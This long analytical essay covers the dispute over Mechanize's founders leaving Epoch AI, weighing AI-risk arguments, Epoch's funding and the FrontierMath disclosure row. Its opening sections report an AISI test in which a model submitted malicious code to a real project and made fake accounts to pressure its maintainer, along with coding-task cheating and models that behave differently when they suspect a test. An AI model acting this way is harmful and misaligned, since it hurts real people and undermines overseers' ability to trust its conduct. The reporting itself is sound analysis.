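More recent evidence is harder to excuse. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created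 fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

At first AISI could not tell to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional test. In October its researchers replayed the scenario and published the results as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. They found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

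The setting was unusual, since the challenge called for hacking and the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Serious incidents also seem to be rare. When Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million test transcripts with signs of internet access, it found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. None of this is evidence of a plan to seize power. But the replay weakens Erdil's argument, because most people judge a model by its answers, and Mythos 5 gave good answers about an attack that it would then carry out.

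METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published in August, is a bigger problem for him. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report treats misalignment as one of three catastrophic threats. METR's best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If today's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, their record is little evidence that the more capable models Mechanize is working towards will be safe.

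### Objections to the company

When Mechanize launched, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the founders had no sensible solution to gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AIs take over economic and political roles, which can happen without a revolt. Kulveit later quoted a 2023 comment in which Barnett described a very similar scenario. People would hand control to AIs that at first served them willingly, but the AIs' values would then drift until they stopped listening to people. Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and said "it would also be very bad".

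Barnett replied that he had worded the scenario poorly, but that it was still his best guess at how things could go wrong. He objects to AIs taking power by force, but thinks a voluntary transfer through law and trade would probably be good, or at least neutral, and he hopes his work will enable it. He would consider it bad if large numbers of people became destitute and died, but he expects abundance to prevent that. Distinguishing between forced and voluntary transfers does not solve the problem in his own scenario, where people give up power voluntarily and the AIs change afterwards.

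Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people and would contribute directly to runaway AI. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, was more worried about autonomy. He thought it would be the slowest part of AGI to arrive, and Mechanize was working directly on it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at Cambridge, defended the company. He wants specialised AI that automates particular tasks, not general superintelligence, and he saw Mechanize as a step in that direction. Ngo replied that it was among the least specialised AI products he had heard a company pitch. The announcement supports Ngo's view, since the skills it describes, such as coordinating with colleagues and coping with interruptions, are useful in almost any job. Mechanize later narrowed its focus to coding, but coding is also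 the skill AI companies most need to speed up their own research, which strengthens Aguirre's objection.

A single startup may not matter much. Aguirre noted that many of the world's biggest companies were already trying to automate labour, and the founders argue that others would do the work if they didn't. Mowshowitz had stopped worrying about extra money going into AI and cared more about which abilities a company was developing. Even a small effect could be good or harmful, though. If Mechanize brings full automation forward by one day, it saves at most about 170,000 lives on the UN's figure, and any danger from arriving a day sooner counts against that.

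Mowshowitz thought the plan could make sense only if superintelligence was far off, because practical automation would then mostly give people useful tools. If superintelligence is near, Mechanize shortens the time left to prepare. Erdil now gives a 10 to 20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years. If delay could reduce extinction risk only in that scenario, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk there by about 4 to 8 percentage points to reach the 0.76-point threshold overall. That is a large reduction, and neither side has good evidence on whether a year's delay could achieve it.

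### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (November 2025) answered the critics who say their work will destroy the world. They targeted the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods give AIs alien goals, and that AIs more powerful than people would kill everyone in pursuing them.

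The founders' main complaint is that this theory makes no prediction anyone can check against existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite cases of bad behaviour, including a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler and a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. The founders reply that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. They also object to the suggestion that a model's friendliness might be an act, arguing that by the same reasoning a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

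S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that does not make his arguments irrelevant. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum made better replies. One said that some failures, such as sophisticated deception, should appear only in very capable models, so their absence from weaker ones is little comfort. This is reasonable, though it leaves the theory hard to test. Another said that goals need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish desires would be dangerous too. This is a strong reply because the founders treat human-like faults as reassuring. They also say that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, so Mythos 5's fake accounts should now worry them.

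The book compares training to evolution, which gave people tastes nobody could have predicted, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection acts only on genes, which contain nothing a brain learns during life, while training directly adjusts every weight in a network. They prefer to compare training to upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. A forum commenter replies that developers train models with simple rules for scoring and for updating the weights, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Developers can change every weight without knowing which changes would produce the right goals.

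Some readers distrusted the essay because its authors profit from building AI. Barnett said he had expressed the same doubts about AI risk since at least 2023, before he intended to start a company. One of Barnett's defenders pointed out that Yudkowsky earns $600,000 a year from his institute, so readers could suspect him of a financial motive too.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers get only one try, because their methods must already work when AIs first become able to kill everyone. The founders expect AIs to gain power gradually. They think AIs will pass through a stage in which they are like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world, and that developers can find and correct mistakes during that stage. OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by correcting mistakes as it found them. But developers can only correct mistakes they recognise.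 When AISI's researchers tried newer Claude models in the Mythos 5 scenario, the models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave when they thought nobody was watching.

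## The dispute over Epoch AI's association with Mechanize

Some critics objected that the three founders had built up skills and reputations at an institute funded by people worried about AI, and had then started a company to speed AI up. This objection did not depend on whether automation is dangerous. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor" in a reply that Dyos quotes. That accusation covers several charges, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

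### Whether the founders had been allies

Ngo made the charge more carefully. He wrote that the AI safety community is very good at finding levers of power over AI, and that this keeps leading people to grab them. The community consists of researchers, funders and forum writers who work to prevent AI catastrophes, many of whom belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The levers Ngo meant were evals, tests of what a model can do. He found it jarring that people who had made evals as a public good were now using that work to speed up AI.

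Besiroglu disputed that the founders had ever been part of the community. Ngo then said in an update, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that they were a less central example than he had thought, but that they had benefited enough from engaging with the community for his criticism to stand.

Tao Lin, who had talked to all three founders over several years, backed Besiroglu. Lin said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration, so there was nothing to feel betrayed about. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He said they had clearly communicated safety priorities online, and he quoted a statement from three months earlier, "I personally take AI risks seriously". But Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that statement, and he was not joining Mechanize. It is evidence of how Epoch presented itself, but little evidence about the three who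 left.

Barnett has the best defence against the charge of deception. One defender said Barnett had spent at least two and a half years arguing publicly and in great detail against slowing AI down. If so, he did not deceive anyone by acting on that opinion, even though it was unpopular. One critic accepted this and instead blamed Besiroglu, who as a co-founder of Epoch shared responsibility for what it told people and whom it hired.

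### What Epoch's donors paid for

Epoch's biggest donor by far is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists these grants from it:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
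| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The funder's own pages confirm the first four grants, which total $13.2 million. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* places the first under "potential risks from advanced AI", and the later three carry the same label. That supports the critics, since the money came from a budget for reducing AI risk. The descriptions of the work are more neutral, and none mentions slowing AI down. Open Philanthropy says the $6.9 million grant supports research on machine learning trends to help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects. It gave the much smaller "worldview investigations"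 grant for work "related to AI", with no further detail. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, a page from Open Philanthropy's main backer, describes the $4.1 million grant in similar terms, though it dates the award to February 2025.

One critic initially accused Barnett of taking money from people who wanted to slow AI and using the results to speed it up. The critic corrected this after another commenter pointed out that the funders had wanted to understand AI's progress without accidentally adding to it.

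Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Epoch owed anyone a refund. In February 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, so donors could have paid for years in which its outlook no longer matched the one that attracted their gifts. The commenter suggested that if these donors would not have given had they known, Epoch might have a duty to return the unspent money or pass it on. The commenter's analogy was a progressive campaign group that turned moderate, which should not spend progressives' donations on its new cause. The commenter was not accusing Epoch of anything, and granted that its change was smaller and that donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Someone else asked whether the careers charity 80,000 Hours would then owe refunds for its own turn towards AI.

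Epoch's main donor does not seem to have felt cheated. Its October 2026 grant was larger than the total it had given Epoch through the end of 2025. The donor still wanted Epoch's research, whether or not it approved of Mechanize.

Besiroglu was advertising for engineers to join Mechanize while he and Erdil were still at Epoch. One critic thought it highly probable that Open Philanthropy's money had supported early work on the company through their salaries, but had no direct evidence, and agreed to correct an earlier comment that implied the funder had knowingly backed Mechanize. Barnett said that the company was new and separately funded, with no financial or operational overlap, although his two co-founders' time at the two organisations evidently did overlap.

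### Benchmarks, and the trouble over FrontierMath

Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have had to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks. Barnett replied that the company did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. A critic complained that the word "meaningfully" gave Barnett a lot of leeway. Barnett answered that he had clearly denied the accusation and that nobody had offered evidence for it.

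The suspicion was understandable. In January 2025 Epoch was developing a benchmark of how well AI uses a computer, which is close to what Mechanize set out to build in April. While at Epoch, the founders had also argued in print that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, which became the central bet of Mechanize's announcement. But people often have an idea at one job and pursue it at the next. A critic who later searched for signs that the founders had done hands-on job-automation research at Epoch, such as building a benchmark of office work, found none.

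Benchmarks can speed up AI development even if nobody takes them to a new employer. A developer that can run a hard test at any time can try it on many small models, see which design changes raise the score, and keep those. A single score for the finished model is much less useful because the design decisions have already been made. In December 2024, Ngo warned that publishing evals and raising awareness inside the labs looked very similar to what someone would do to accelerate automated AI research. Epoch acknowledges on its funding page that many of its projects may help advance the technology, and says it chooses them because their main purpose is to improve public understanding.

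Epoch's link to OpenAI had already drawn criticism three months before Mechanize's launch. The criticism concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch announced in November 2024. Earlier models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled o3, which solved just over 25%. A few hours earlier, Epoch had updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. According to Fortune (2025), a contractor for Epoch then complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known of the link. Besiroglu apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

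The contract does not fully excuse Epoch AI's silence about the funding. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admitted that the institute had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and that many had not known. It also disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing. Besiroglu had earlier described this set as though it already existed.

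OpenAI had promised not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. One contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would help, since it was hard to see how anyone could check it. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the data to guide o3's development. That may well be true, as there was little time between the delivery of the problems and o3's unveiling. The contributors have a grievance even if it is. Some would probably have declined to work for an AI company, and others had presumably accepted lower pay because they thought they were helping a charity.

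When Besiroglu launched Mechanize in April, he had recently apologised for not disclosing another company's role. Nat Friedman, who had funded FrontierMath's pilot, also invested in Mechanize. Friedman backs many AI ventures, so this is weak evidence of anything improper.

### Sevilla's good wishes and the 100-year wait

Epoch reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some critics took as a tacit endorsement. Sevilla then wrote at length on the forum and on X, saying that he was staying at Epoch and that his views were his own. He said the staff held a range of opinions, which he thought helped them work out what would happen. He also said he had started Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of those risks as he learned more.

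He forecast that AI would automate nearly all of society by about 2045, the same year Erdil gave for the automation of remote work. He put the chance that AI would turn out bad for humans overall at 15%, and worried less about a violent takeover than about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment. On balance he favoured faster development. He said he "selfishly" wanted his friends and family to benefit, and that whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20 might matter a great deal for some of his older relatives.

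Sevilla also said he would refuse to wait 100 years even if the wait cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He did not think anyone actually faced this choice. If only people now alive count, refusing makes sense because hardly any of them would live to see the safer AI. But he added that he would seriously consider waiting if it made the risk 100 times smaller. The risk would then be 0.15%, less than one percentage point below the 1% he rejected, and everyone he knew would still probably be dead. So either he gives future people some weight, or he was expressing a feeling rather than a calculation.

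One commenter was disappointed that he held these values at all, since many effective altruists regard impartial concern for everyone's welfare as a core principle. Another replied that hardly anyone in the movement asks people to care about strangers as much as the people they love. The critics then narrowed their complaint to his job. They argued that a politician may love his mother but should not give her interests extra weight when he votes on a bill, and that someone whose work affects risks everyone faces might have a similar duty.

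Sevilla's defenders answered that Epoch's work could help his relatives only by helping people alive today in general, and that many effective altruists also put people alive today ahead of future generations. This is mostly right, but a 60-year-old has more to gain from faster AI development than a child does, so someone thinking chiefly of elderly relatives will accept more risk than the public as a whole should.

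Sevilla said he had turned down chances to join major AI labs because he believed Epoch's work did more good. One of his sharper critics credited Epoch with being unusually open about its motives, and guessed that for every organisation like it there were at least three that only pretended to care about extinction.

### Leaving, and whom to hire next

Barnett denied that being paid from a philanthropic grant bound him to the funder's views forever. As far as he knew, the grant had never mentioned slowing AI. He still considers himself an effective altruist, and thinks opposition to faster AI has become "sacred" in a movement that should treat it as an open question. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who disagrees with him about AI still saw his time at Epoch as a fair trade between people whose values partly overlapped.

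A commenter pointed out that the critics' case requires only a temporary duty, not a lifelong one. Governments often bar departing officials from certain jobs for a time, partly to avoid even the appearance that they are profiting from public service. Similarly, people would think badly of a lawyer who spent years learning the trade at an environmental charity and then went straight to a timber company for more money. Even so, this commenter would probably have cleared Barnett. The comparison with government is also weak because officials know about the restrictions when they take the job, and nobody in the dispute produced evidence that the founders had made Epoch a similar promise.

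The forum writer Chris Leong thought the affair had damaged trust. He argued that forecasting institutes need staff who disagree about AI risk, and that outsiders need to be able to share information with them freely. Both become harder if the sceptics use what they learn to profit from the AI boom. He concluded that such institutes should be more careful about whom they hire. An Epoch employee replied that this would lead to an intellectual bubble. Another commenter saw no way to hire people with varied opinions while ensuring that none would found an AI company, and warned that an institute staffed only by believers in short timelines would just repeat what it had believed when it hired them.

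Some candidates escape this dilemma, such as people who expect AGI to take decades but still don't want to hurry it. But hiring only such people would have excluded Barnett and probably Erdil, whose arguments for long timelines were among the more useful things Epoch produced. Several commenters drew a less drastic lesson, that funders should ask what a whole organisation believes instead of judging only the proposal in front of them. People who work near AI safety are not necessarily committed to it, and data on AI's progress is as useful for speeding it up as for slowing it down.

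Leong also expected Epoch to find fundraising harder. The damage to its fundraising seems to have been slight. Besides Coefficient Giving's large grant, Epoch received two grants totaling $646,000 in 2026 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival.

Epoch has since described its purpose more explicitly. *What is Epoch?*, which Sevilla published in June 2025, defines the mission as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading. Epoch's *For press* page now describes a "nonadvocacy" institute with a neutral perspective, and its funding page says staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. After FrontierMath, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. It still takes contracts from OpenAI, including an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, and invests part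 of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Its published commitments cover sponsors and data, and don't prevent researchers from leaving to found an AI company, as Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett did with Mechanize.
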